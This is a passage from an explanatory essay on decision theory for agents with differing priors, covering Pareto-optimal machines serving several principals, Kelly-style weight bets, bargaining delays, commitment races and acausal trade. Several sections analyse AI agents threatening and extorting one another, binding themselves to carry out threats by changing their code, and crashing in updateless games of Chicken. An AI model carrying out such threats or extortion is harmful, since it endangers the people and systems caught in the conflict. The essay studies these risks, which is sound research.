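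The proof also uses an equivalent description in which the machine does have a single prior. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, treats the weights as the machine's beliefs about an imaginary coin. If the coin landed one way, the world works as the first principal believes and the machine should serve that principal's goals. If it landed the other way, the same holds for the second principal. The machine never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how it landed. A machine that plans in the standard way for this imaginary problem follows a Pareto-optimal policy for the real one.

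The coin corresponds to no fact in the world, and it ties how the world works to what is worth pursuing, which people usually keep separate. Critch suggests that a person who reasoned roughly like this might feel that observing the world was answering moral questions.

Mongin's theorem does not apply to the machine because the theorem assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. For Critch and Russell's machine, the value of giving something to a principal depends on how likely that principal thought the current state was. Mongin confirms in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the impossibility disappears if utilities may depend on the state without restriction. However, the agent's choices then no longer reveal its probabilities, because only the products of probability and utility affect those choices. Mongin thinks that allowing this weakens Bayesianism.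 This loss matters less to the principals, who care about what the machine does, not which probabilities it has.

The second step of the proof, unlike the first, can fail when payoffs in one branch depend on what the machine does in another. The first step still works in counterfactual mugging, as long as the predictor can tell which policy the machine drew at the start. Critch lists problems with predictors among the theorem's limitations, and warns that others could extort a machine whose makers ignored these problems.

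Suppose a machine serves the optimist and the sceptic from the mugging, and the coin lands heads. If the machine applies the moving weights and ignores the tails branch, it counts only the $100 loss and refuses to pay. But it could follow a policy of paying with the optimist's money and giving the optimist any reward. The optimist values this policy at $450 and the sceptic values it at $0, while both value refusing at $0. Refusing is therefore not Pareto-optimal, and the machine should pay even after seeing heads. In problems like this, the machine has to maximise the original sum over whole policies, as an updateless agent would.

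### A bet on the colour of a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Both value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

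If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice's expected utility by her own prior is

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

and Bob's, by his, is also 27. Both prefer this to splitting, although they know that one of them will get nothing.

A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20, whatever the colour. The robot therefore gives everything to Bob if r is below 1/3, splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives everything to Alice if r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3, it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving Bob everything, so it could choose between them by colour, but Alice would still get at most 20 rather than 27.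 At exactly 2/3, Bob would likewise get at most 20.

If the weights can move, the robot can start with a weight of 0.5 each for Alice and Bob. A red cake was nine times as likely under Alice's prior as under Bob's, so if the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving it all to Alice then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, giving it all to Bob scores 27, splitting it still scores 20, and giving it all to Alice scores 3.

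Splitting the cake is sometimes a better policy than betting. If Alice and Bob each valued half a cake at 28, splitting would score 28 and the robot would split the cake whatever its colour. With equal starting weights, splitting is better exactly when each of them values half a cake at more than 27, which is also when both would turn down the bet.

Critch and Russell expect contracts between parties with different beliefs to contain implicit bets of this kind, and suggest that making the bets explicit could help negotiators. They hope that companies or states will find a jointly owned AI system more attractive if it accounts for their different beliefs, and so have less reason to race to build separate ones. Such an agreement lasts only if whoever loses the bet keeps to it. An updateless party will do so if it expects that the other would have kept to it after losing.

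### The safe again

The same method solves Dai's problem. Suppose the merged AI gives AIs A and B equal starting weights. If it leaves the safe alone and gives each of them the use of a dollar, each gets 2, so the weighted sum is 2. If it tries both combinations and gives the contents to whichever AI had the right one, each expects 2.7 by its own prior, so the weighted sum is 2.7. The merged AI therefore tries both combinations. It doesn't use the figure of 0.45, which described neither AI's opinion.

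So far the merger only matches what the AIs could do apart. They can gain from it if the merged AI tries the combinations one after the other. Suppose it tries A's first and the safe opens. It has saved the second dollar. B had given this event a probability of zero, so B's weight falls to zero, and A gets both the contents and the dollar. If a second dollar is as useful as the first, A expects

0.9 × (3 + 2) = 4.5

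B is certain that the first try will fail and that the merged AI will then try B's combination, so B still expects 2.7. If a coin toss decides whose combination goes first, each AI expects 3.6, so both would agree to merge.

Dai's message also gives an example in which the AIs disagree about goals instead of facts. One AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 unit if at least 60 percent becomes staples. They could fight, but a war might leave both with nothing. Suppose a merged AI would have an 80 percent chance of success with paperclips and a 70 percent chance with staples. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it always makes paperclips, so the staples AI refuses to merge. Both might accept a merged AI that tosses a coin to choose its goal. But an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery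 to the best of its prizes, so it has no reason of its own to toss the coin.

Critch and Russell's theorem allows the coin toss only as one of several tied options. With weights of 7/15 for paperclips and 8/15 for staples, both goals and any lottery between them score the same, so the weights do not determine which lottery the merged AI chooses. Critch also notes that weights pick out an edge of the polygon, and that principals who want a particular point on it have to specify that point separately. Dai's conclusion about rationality therefore holds in a weaker form. The merged AI can maximise a weighted sum, but its makers also have to tell it how to break ties.

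### Moving weights as Kelly bets

Demski, in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, applies the theorem to agents that settle on a joint policy among themselves instead of building a machine to serve them. Demski shows that their weights change as if they were bettors' bankrolls under the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much of one's money to stake. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. If a bettor gives an event a probability of p, and the odds on offer would be fair at a probability of q, the bettor should stake a fraction

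f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

of their wealth, provided p is greater than q. This has the same result as staking the fraction p on the event and the rest against it. If the event happens, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/q, and if it does not, by (1 − p)/(1 − q).

If several bettors bet with each other and q is the average of their probabilities, weighted by their wealth, the losers pay exactly what the winners collect. Each bettor's share of the total wealth is multiplied by p/q, just as Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis that gave the event a probability of p. In the cake example, Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, and q for a red cake is also 0.5. Under the formula, Alice stakes 80 percent of her weight, or 0.4, on red. If the cake is red, she wins 0.4 from Bob and the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, as in the theorem.

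Demski found this puzzling. The Kelly criterion suits someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, and an earlier post, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, argued that the best arguments for the rule all depend on this assumption or something like it. But an agent's utility is rarely the logarithm of its weight. Usually a small change in weight doesn't affect what the group does unless the weight crosses a tipping point, where the best policy changes completely. For Alice, the tipping points are at 1/3 and 2/3. If she cared only about cake, she would need to win just over 1/6 of the total weight to get all of a red cake, and would have no reason to stake as much as 0.4. Demski concluded that the bets are altruistic, because the agents exchange weight this way to keep the joint policy Pareto-optimal rather than to benefit themselves.

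A commenter disagreed, arguing that self-interest is enough to explain the bets. Alice and Bob both stop wanting the bet when the value of half a cake reaches 27, which is also where the weighted sum starts to favour splitting. Unlike money, the commenter said, the weight a loser has left gives it no direct benefit. It reflects how badly the loser was willing to do in a world it thought unlikely. Some exchanges of weight don't change what the group does, but they do no harm either. And the theorem shows only that one can describe a Pareto-optimal policy in terms of such bets, so other descriptions may be possible. A reply in the thread conceded the point, since every party would accept a Pareto-improving bet, or at least not object to it, for selfish reasons.

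This is right about whole policies, but Demski's puzzle still applies to the weights. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on weights of 0.7 for her and 0.3 for him. If the weights stay fixed, Alice gets the whole cake every time, worth 30. If they move, the robot gives a green cake to Bob, and Alice expects only 27. A selfish Alice would refuse to let these weights move. She would need a starting weight of at least 18/19, or about 0.95, to be sure of the whole cake under moving weights. The bets are in each party's interest only as part of an agreement that also settles the starting weights, and the same starting weights can lead to different outcomes under the two schemes.

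Another commenter thought other betting rules would also work, such as everyone staking the same fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. The odds would be the same in the first round, but a reply pointed out that the weights would then change too little. Suppose Alice and Bob stake half the Kelly amount. After a red cake their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 21. If half a cake is worth 22 to each, the robot splits the cake, and both get 22 instead of the 27 each could have expected.

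One comment describes a group that lives through every possible future. The members' priors represent how much each member cares about the different futures, and when they bet, they trade influence in one future for influence in another. This applies Dai's reading of priors as values to a group. On this reading, Alice cares less about green cakes, so she trades away her say over them for more say over red ones. She and Bob don't have to disagree about how likely a red cake is.

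### Agreement for opposite reasons

Critch and Russell require that if both principals, each judging by their own prior, prefer one policy to another, the machine must not choose the one they consider worse. Mongin denies that such agreement always deserves respect. In his main example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people expect the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that the old way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without endangering it. Both groups want the bridge, but they disagree about what it will do and about what would be good.

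Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that an observer who has to decide whether to build the bridge needs reasons, and that people's preference for it is not one. Only their reasons for preferring it could count, and these contradict each other. In his view, the organisation should not base its case for funding on the agreement, though it doesn't follow that it should refuse to build the bridge.

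In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) compare two mathematically identical trades. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas and the other has the opposite taste, so they swap until each has only their favourite fruit. In the second, two people each have a dollar. One thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year and the other thinks the chance is 1/3, so they bet their dollars on the price. Each person expects to gain by the same amount in both trades. An observer has no reason to discourage the fruit trade, since tastes cannot be mistaken, but might well discourage the bet, because the two probabilities cannot both be right.

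They propose a stricter test for improvements. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must also be a single belief, which nobody needs to actually hold, under which they would all prefer it. Suppose an inventor gives a new company a 90 percent chance of success but is unwilling to risk her own money, while an investor who doesn't mind risk gives it only 30 percent. If the investor puts up $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit, both are better off by their own beliefs. Both would also agree to the deal if they shared the inventor's belief, so it passes the test. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that this test may be too narrow for non-Bayesian agents.

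The cake bet fails because no single probability of a red cake makes it better than splitting for both Alice and Bob. Alice needs a probability above 2/3, and Bob needs one below 1/3. At the safe, the result depends on the alternative. Trying both combinations fails when the alternative is leaving the safe alone, because each AI would need a probability above 2/3 for its own combination, and only one combination can be right. But if the AIs were going to try both combinations anyway, the merger passes. The merged AI can try them one at a time, in an order chosen by coin toss, which may save a dollar. Each AI gains from this under any belief that gives both combinations some chance.

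### If priors are values

Gilboa and colleagues accept that their analysis would be "useless" if probabilities were merely part of a mathematical description of someone's preferences. The oil bet would then be no different from the fruit trade. They call this view coherent but do not hold it. They point out that economists update probabilities on new information but keep utilities fixed. People also ask experts for probabilities but not for tastes, and criticise each other's odds as unreasonable.

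The first of these arguments is weaker for updateless agents, because new information changes neither their priors nor their utility functions. If priors are values, as Dai suggests, the agreement between Alice and Bob is no more spurious than an agreement to swap fruit.

The argument about experts is harder to dismiss. An expert who had seen the cake being baked could tell Alice and Bob what colour it was, and they would then give the same odds on its colour without changing their priors. If such an expert is available before the robot acts, an observer can reasonably ask whether Alice and Bob should consult the expert instead of betting. But no expert can help the optimist and the sceptic, because they already know how their coin landed. An observer who objects to their bet therefore has to show that one of them began with the wrong prior, not just that their priors differ.

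Even where the objection holds, it applies to an outside observer. Alice gains 7 units from the cake bet by her own prior, and her gain is no smaller because Bob agrees for the opposite reason. Two parties that build a machine for themselves can therefore accept the bet without settling who is right. A company or government that builds one for other people is in the position of Mongin's international organisation. If those people's agreement depends on beliefs that cannot all be true, the builder needs a better reason than that agreement.

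## Bargaining and threats when neither side's prior will move

Parties that keep separate agents instead of merging them still have to divide the gains from cooperation. Talks may drag on if each side expects better terms later. Since at least the 1930s, economists have blamed this kind of optimism for strikes, lawsuits and other costly delays. Agents with different priors can keep such expectations even when the expectations are common knowledge, which agents with a common prior could not do.

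### Optimism about future offers

Yildiz (2003), in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, models two players dividing a dollar. In each round, one of them is chosen at random to propose a split, which the other accepts or refuses. The dollar loses value with each round of delay. Proposing is an advantage because the proposer only has to offer the other player as much as waiting would be worth to them. The players disagree about who is likely to propose in future rounds, and each knows what the other thinks.

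Suppose there are two rounds, the dollar shrinks to 60 cents in the second, and each player is certain of being the proposer in that round. The second-round proposer can take all 60 cents, since the other player would get nothing by refusing. Each player therefore refuses anything below 60 cents in the first round. They cannot both get that much from a dollar, so they wait, and one of them ends up with nothing.

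Suppose there are four rounds, and the dollar keeps 60 percent of its value from each round to the next. The players will deadlock in the third round for the same reason as before. In the second, they know that refusing means waiting until the fourth, when only 36 percent of the current value will remain. The second-round proposer can therefore offer 36 percent and keep 64. In the first round, each player expects to be that proposer, so each demands 64 percent of 60 cents, or about 38 cents. A dollar covers both demands, so the players agree immediately.

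More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the players give to being the proposer in a certain round, and let y = p₁ + p₂ − 1 measure their combined optimism. Let δ be the share of value that survives a round of delay, and S the sum of what the two players expect from the next round. They deadlock when δS is greater than 1. Otherwise they agree, and the sum of what they expect from the current round is

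1 + y × (1 − δS)

where 1 − δS is the extra amount that the proposer gets. If the players expect a lot from the next round, this amount is small, so even extreme optimism about proposing can't raise their expectations much. Yildiz proves that two players who will remain optimistic for long enough agree immediately. They can deadlock only near a deadline. If a round of delay costs 1 percent, the deadlock lasts at most 68 rounds.

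*Waiting to settle* (Ali 2006) shows that lasting optimism can delay agreement when three players must all consent. In one example, the players have five rounds to divide a dollar that keeps 57 percent of its value from each round to the next, and each is certain of always being the proposer. Working backwards as before, the proposer in the second round would keep about 60 percent of what is left. Each player expects to be that proposer, so in the first round each demands about 34 cents, and the three demands add up to slightly more than a dollar. The players therefore wait one round and lose 43 percent of the value. This happens only if they are extremely optimistic. With moderate optimism, they agree immediately if the talks can last long enough, and even extremely optimistic players lose almost nothing if offers follow each other quickly.

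Two players can also fail to agree if they are optimistic about what they could take without the other's consent. In Yildiz's main model, they are optimistic about their shares of a future agreement, so each player's optimism limits what the other can hope to get. Suppose instead that each is certain it could take 90 percent of the dollar's remaining value in the next round without the other's consent. If the dollar will be worth 60 cents by then, each demands at least 54 cents now, and no split can satisfy both, however long the talks last. The two overconfident powers in Forethought's example were in a similar position, because neither needed the other's permission to win.

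### Waiting to persuade

In the main model of Yildiz (2003), the players don't change their minds about who will propose. In *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004), they learn from who has proposed so far. This gives both a reason to wait, because each expects to make most of the offers and thinks the other will soon notice this and settle for less.

After t rounds in which the first player has made m offers, player i gives the first player a probability of

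(mᵢ + m) / (n + t)

of making any later offer. The number mᵢ reflects player i's initial opinion, and n measures how firmly both players hold their opinions. Suppose n is 10, the first player initially expects to make 80 percent of the offers, and the second expects the first to make only 10 percent. Each round of delay costs 1 percent. By Yildiz's formulas, the players wait exactly twelve rounds and then agree, whoever has made the offers in the meantime. They lose about 11 percent of the value, and both know from the start that this will happen. Each thinks some immediate split would leave both of them better off, but they disagree about which one.

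The players settle when their learning slows down, long before their opinions match. After twelve rounds, the probabilities they assign to making the next proposal still add up to about 1.32. Their optimism would remain large enough to cause delay by itself until round 683. If they had held their initial opinions seven times as firmly (n = 70), neither could have hoped to persuade the other quickly, and they would have agreed immediately.

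Yildiz also expects an optimistic player with firm beliefs to get a better deal if the other side sees no point in trying to persuade it. If players could choose their beliefs before the talks and show them to each other, extreme optimism on both sides would be an equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by choosing differently. If they can't see each other's beliefs, each has a reason to act more optimistic than it is, which can cause further delay.

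Yildiz's players update, but the results suggest that updateless players have one less reason to delay agreement. The optimist and the sceptic from the mugging still have to settle on a rate for their bet on the past toss, but neither gains by waiting for the other's odds to change.

Fixed priors also remove persuasion as a way to settle. Two updating parties that both expect to win a war may revise their demands after the first battles. An updateless party can also learn from a lost battle, and in an ordinary problem it would respond the same way. But if the other side can predict that it will concede after losing battles, that side has a reason to keep fighting until those losses occur. The updateless party may therefore do better, judged by its prior, with a policy of never lowering its demands. If both parties adopt such policies, neither arguments nor battles will lead them to a settlement.

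### Threats that misfire

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) considers AI agents that different developers build separately. One agent, the threatener, demands resources from another, the target, and threatens serious harm if the target refuses. The target doesn't know whether the threatener can bind itself to carry out the threat.

Suppose the target loses 1 unit of utility if it yields and 10 if the threatener carries out the threat. If the target assigns probability p to the threatener having bound itself, refusing has an expected loss of 10p, so the target yields only if p is above 0.1. A threatener that can bind itself will do so if it expects the target to yield, so it has to estimate p.

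Say the target's credence is 0.05. Refusing then has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from yielding, so the target refuses. But the threatener thinks the target's credence is 0.2, which would raise the expected loss from refusing to 2. It therefore expects the target to yield and commits to the threat. When the target refuses, the threatener has to carry out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. Even at a credence of 0.05, the target would have yielded to a smaller demand, such as one that meant a loss of 0.4.

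Only one kind of error has this result:

| Target's credence | Threatener's estimate of it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No threat |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Threat, target yields |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | No threat |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out |

In Clifton's model, the target's credence and the threatener's estimate are equal under a common prior. The target yields if this shared value is above 0.1, and if it is below 0.1, the threatener foresees a refusal and makes no threat. The threatener therefore never has to carry out a threat, but the target can still be extorted.

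Two agents could avoid the disaster without a common prior if the threatener knew the target's credence. A commenter on Clifton's post therefore preferred to describe the problem as not knowing who one is dealing with. The commenter argued that if everything is deterministic and even one side knows this, nobody has to carry out a threat. But the threatener can't rely on the target to report its credence, because the target would want to understate it whatever the truth was. Clifton adds that an AI agent's beliefs may be a complicated property of a neural network, and that an agent can learn little about another's private information by observation. Developers might have to agree in advance on a procedure for fixing such credences.

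An updating target is also vulnerable to a threatener that can prove it has bound itself, because the proof raises the target's credence to one and the target yields. An updateless target can instead choose the policy that was best before it saw the proof. Suppose that by its prior, 95 percent of threateners can predict its policy and will bind themselves only if it would yield, while 5 percent will carry out their threats regardless. Refusing even proven threats then has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with a loss of 1 for yielding. The target therefore refuses, even though it is certain to lose 10 once it has seen the proof.

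### Two updateless drivers

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study the same choice in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. Each can dare (drive on) or swerve, and they crash if both dare. One driver, Alice, faces a predictor that moves first but foresees her whole policy. A normal predictor chooses its best response to that policy. It dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare, and swerves if she would dare regardless. A crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is.

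Alice's payoff is −10 if she crashes and −1 if she swerves against a predictor that dares. If her prior probability that the predictor is crazy is p, always daring has an expected payoff of −10p, because normal predictors give way to that policy. Swerving when the predictor dares has an expected payoff of −1, because both kinds of predictor dare against that policy. Always daring is therefore the better policy if p is below 1/10.

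If p is 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5. Suppose Alice adopts this policy and sees the predictor dare. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she knows this one is crazy. If she is updateless, she still drives on and crashes. An updating driver would swerve and lose only 1, but normal predictors can foresee this, so such a driver loses 1 every time.

Only one driver predicts the other in this game, but the game extends easily to two updateless drivers with the same payoffs. Each assigns probability 0.95 to the other being a normal predictor and 0.05 to the other never yielding. Each therefore expects −0.5 from always daring and −1 from giving way, so both dare and each loses 10.

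Neither driver regrets its policy after the crash. Each had allowed for a 5 percent chance of meeting an opponent that would not yield, and by its own prior, driving on is still worth 0.5 more than yielding. Each can understand exactly why the other drove on, but discussing the crash would give neither a reason to act differently in the same situation.

Their priors conflict, though. Each driver is certain of its own policy but gives the other's policy a probability of only 0.05. If they had a common prior that covered both policies, at least one of them would have expected the other to dare and would have given way. The 0.05 estimate might be accurate if few drivers reason this way, but if every updateless driver does, the chance of meeting one that won't yield is much higher, and daring is a mistake under any prior that reflects that higher chance.

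The drivers could also avoid the crash by recognising that they reason alike. A driver who is certain that the other will choose the same policy values always daring at −10. But this solution depends on how much probability each driver's prior gives to the other reasoning the same way, and the drivers may disagree about that too.

Updateless drivers who repeat the game need not crash forever. Suppose a driver will meet the same opponent every week for a year, and a normal opponent also loses 10 in a crash and 1 by giving way. If the driver's policy is to concede after the first crash, a normal opponent accepts that crash to get its way for the rest of the year. If the policy is to concede only after six crashes, a normal opponent would lose 60 by resisting and 52 by giving way every week, so it gives way. Against an opponent that never yields, the driver loses 60 in the six crashes and 46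 in the remaining weeks. If the driver's prior probability of facing such an opponent is 0.05, this policy has an expected loss of 5.3, compared with 26 for never conceding. Two updateless drivers who both follow it would crash six times and then both give way. Their opinions of each other would play no part in ending the conflict, because each set its limit before the first game.

### Commitment races

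An updating driver can get some of the same advantage by binding itself before the game, for instance by throwing its steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can lead to a race to commit first among agents that choose acts only by their expected consequences. Such agents do not care whether someone else's malice created the situation, so they yield to credible threats. They also threaten anyone who is likely to yield and unlikely to retaliate. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control what the other does.

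In this sense, an agent moves second if it decides after working out what the other has committed to, even if the other won't act for years. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore leave an agent worse off, because it may discover a commitment that it will then want to yield to. Each agent has an incentive to commit before it has thought much about the others, although all of them would do better if everyone thought for longer.

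Kokotajlo writes that "going updateless is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". An updating agent that expects a race to commit first therefore has a reason to become updateless early, when its probability of meeting an unyielding opponent may be little more than a guess. Two agents that do this have also seen less shared evidence that could bring their opinions together, so the race makes conflicting priors more likely.

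Agents can come into conflict even if neither intends to exploit the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about bargaining and then commit themselves to punishing bullies. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the AIs meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and is committed to punishing it.

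These rules can lead to incompatible demands. Suppose the best available deals lie on a straight line between one that gives A 5 and B 10, and one that gives A 10 and B nothing. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, because their product, 50, is the highest available. Each side can gain at most 10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both about 6.7. If A insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 6.7 and B on its Nash share of 10, no deal satisfies both, even though each demand is fair under the rule that side uses.

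Clifton gives a similar example with a repeated game of Chicken in which the players have unequal stakes. If they take turns giving way, one gets an average payoff of 1.75 and the other 0.5. If the first gives way twelve times for every seven times the second does, both average about 0.9. Either arrangement can be an equilibrium, so two development teams could each train their agents to be fair and settle on different arrangements. Each team's agents would cooperate with one another but might repeatedly crash when playing the other team's agents.

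Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not avoid such disasters, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to see the disasters coming and commit to something better. People rarely carry out devastating threats, but AIs may differ, since an AI might bind itself just by changing its code and might find it easier to convince others that it had done so. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious. After first learning of updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that this had not been possible.

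However, bullying becomes less attractive as more agents resist it. In Chicken, swerving is better than daring once more than one opponent in ten refuses to yield. This can restrain agents that know how common resistance is, but it has less effect on an agent that fixed a low estimate before meeting anyone, unless its policy makes its demands depend on what it later finds. Macé and colleagues consider agents that had not even thought of an unyielding opponent when they committed, and would let them revise their priors once they think of one.

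### Would superintelligent agents coordinate?

Soto, whose version of the mugging supplied the sums used earlier, argues that updateless agents have no general solution to this problem. An agent can avoid crashes by letting its actions depend on what it learns about an opponent, but the opponent may be able to exploit this. Soto finds no rule for deciding which facts to respond to that is valid whatever the agent believes. Each updateless agent has to decide using its prior, before it has the information that would show whether it decided well. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that work badly together.

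Soto argues that an agent would still be open to exploitation if it learned everything first and then decided which facts to use. That decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so an opponent could exploit it in the same way. If the decision did not depend on those facts, the agent would just be updateless about them.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that being updateless does not mean refusing to learn or fearing information. He argued that an updateless agent responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted, and that this protects it from being harmed by information. It should never need to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent punishes it for having learned something, even though that agent loses by doing so.

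Soto agreed, and admitted that calling such agents scared of information had been a caricature. The problem was whether an agent should let its actions depend on the information, and agents with different priors would answer differently. In the two-sided game of Chicken, both drivers may know everything about each other by the time they meet and still crash, even though neither, judging by its own prior, has lost anything by learning it. Yudkowsky's point holds for each driver separately, but it doesn't show that their policies will be compatible.

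Soto also took Yudkowsky to believe that superintelligences would be smart enough to avoid such failures. Greater intelligence helps with a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but it doesn't help an agent beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against the copy. Smarter agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but they can also find cleverer ways to get a larger share.

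The comparison with Go has a weakness, because one player has to lose at Go, while both drivers in Chicken want to avoid a crash. Soto accepts that the ability to cooperate might grow faster than the ability to exploit, but considers this an extra assumption that needs its own argument. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

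*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, is more confident. It argues that agents that make a demand and never negotiate have no power in acausal trade. Either they are stupid, or more intelligent beings created them after committing to a position, in which case others would deal with the creators instead. This may be a good reason to ignore a machine built just to be stubborn, but it helps less when two capable agents each adopted a policy in good faith before either knew about the other. The post compares committing without reading the other side's commitments to the game of Chicken, though with more options than driving straight or swerving.

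A commenter on Soto's post suggested that updateless agents could choose a joint policy using a shared rule for settling conflicts of interest. If they agreed on the rule, each could work out the best joint policy and carry out its own part. In Chicken, they might let a fair coin decide who swerves, giving each an expected loss of 0.5.

Each driver still has to prefer the coin by its own prior. A driver that assigns probability 0.08 to an unyielding opponent values daring at −0.8 and would rather use the coin. At 0.03, it values daring at −0.3 and would rather dare. At 0.05, it is indifferent. The drivers also have to choose the same rule, and two reasonable rules can conflict, as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky example shows. Agreeing to seek a Pareto-optimal joint policy would not be enough, because there may be many.

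Soto had a further objection. To follow a shared rule, an agent has to think about what the others will do, and in a commitment race this may look too dangerous by its prior. The proposal can work if agents start with a high enough probability that the others will do their part. How high depends on the game. Suppose a driver could either follow the coin or always give way at a cost of 1. An opponent that doesn't follow the coin always dares, so following it against such an opponent means a crash half the time and an expected cost of 5.5. If the driver thinks the other will follow the coin with probability r, it does better with the coin when

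0.5r + 5.5 × (1 − r) < 1

so r must be above 0.9.

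## Acausal trade between agents with different priors

In acausal trade, the parties cannot communicate or affect each other, and neither ever finds out whether the other did its part. Each acts only on its reasoning about what the other does, so the value of the trade depends on probabilities that experience may never correct.

### Paying someone out of reach

Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and must reply without consulting the others. A person who answers C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other nineteen. A person who answers D adds $5 to their own. D pays $5 more whatever the others do, but if everyone answers D they get $5 each, and if everyone answers C they get $38 each. Someone who thinks like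 the others can expect them to answer as she does. If her answering C raises the probability that each of the others does so by d, C is the better answer when

19 × $2 × d > $5

so d must be more than about 0.13.

The same reasoning might apply to civilisations too far apart to interact, if the universe is large enough to contain many agents who think alike but want different things. In Oesterheld's example, one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can raise its own utility by 1, or raise the utility of distant agents who value things like art and science by 100. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that it could easily relieve. If each helps the other, both do better by their own standards, provided they care about what happens in places they will never see.

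*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) calls this evidential cooperation, because an agent's own choice is its evidence about what similar agents choose. Agents that are not similar might predict each other by simulation instead, but if each simulates the other simulating it, the process may never end. *Acausal normalcy* suggests that agents could write out arguments or proofs about each other, which would take much less computation and avoid the regress. Treutlein sees no sharp distinction between trade based on similarity and trade based on prediction, but thinks only superhuman AI systems are likely to manage the second.

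Proving what an agent would do doesn't prove that the agent exists. Suppose two agents can each give the other x units of utility by losing x²/2 of their own, so that the marginal loss is x. If both are certain that the other exists and will reciprocate, each should give 1. Each then loses 0.5 and receives 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If each thinks the other exists only with probability q, it should give only q, because beyond that point the marginal loss exceeds the expected return. It loses q²/2 and expects to receive q × q, so its expected net gain is q²/2. At q = 0.5, this is 0.125. Armstrong called this a "double decrease" because the other agent is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does.

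The two agents may hold different probabilities, q₁ and q₂. The amounts they give, x and y, then leave no room for a further deal that suits both when

x × y = q₁ × q₂

so one sceptical party reduces the trade for both. If the first agent is certain of the second, but the second gives the first a probability of only 0.01, the first might give 0.2 in return for 0.05.

### Types and beliefs about types

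Treutlein's model has a large but finite number of universes, with one agent in each. Every agent has a type, which fixes its goals and what it can do for the goals of other types. All agents start from a common prior over types. Each then learns its own type and conditions on it, and because universes may resemble one another, an agent may conclude that its own type is more common than the prior suggested. The expected utility of an agent of type t is

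EUₜ = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

where n is the number of universes, the sum runs over all types t′, p(t′ | t) is the probability that the agent gives to another universe's agent being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is the utility that an agent of type t′ produces for the goals of type t.

When n is large, the first term hardly matters, because an agent's own universe is only one of many. The agent's choice still matters a great deal if all other agents of its type choose the same way. The agent therefore compares what its type would give up with what the other types would give in return, weighting each by how common it thinks that type is.

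An agent's doubts about whether others will reciprocate have the same effect as doubts about whether they exist. Suppose an agent thinks that two types are equally common, but that half of its own type and only a sixth of the other reason in the way the trade requires. For every three universes in which its own type cooperates, it expects one in which the other type cooperates in return. This is equivalent to everyone reciprocating and the agent giving its own type a probability of 3/4. Treutlein shows that, in a large enough universe, only this ratio matters, not the total number of agents who fail to reciprocate.

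The agents also have to settle on the same deal without discussing it. Treutlein first tests which deals could be stable using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's act has the highest expected utility given what it shows about the others. But every outcome that leaves all types at least as well off as they would be without cooperation is such an equilibrium, so the condition rules out very little. Treutlein therefore uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. It follows from a few simple axioms, so agents looking for an obvious choice might all arrive at it independently.

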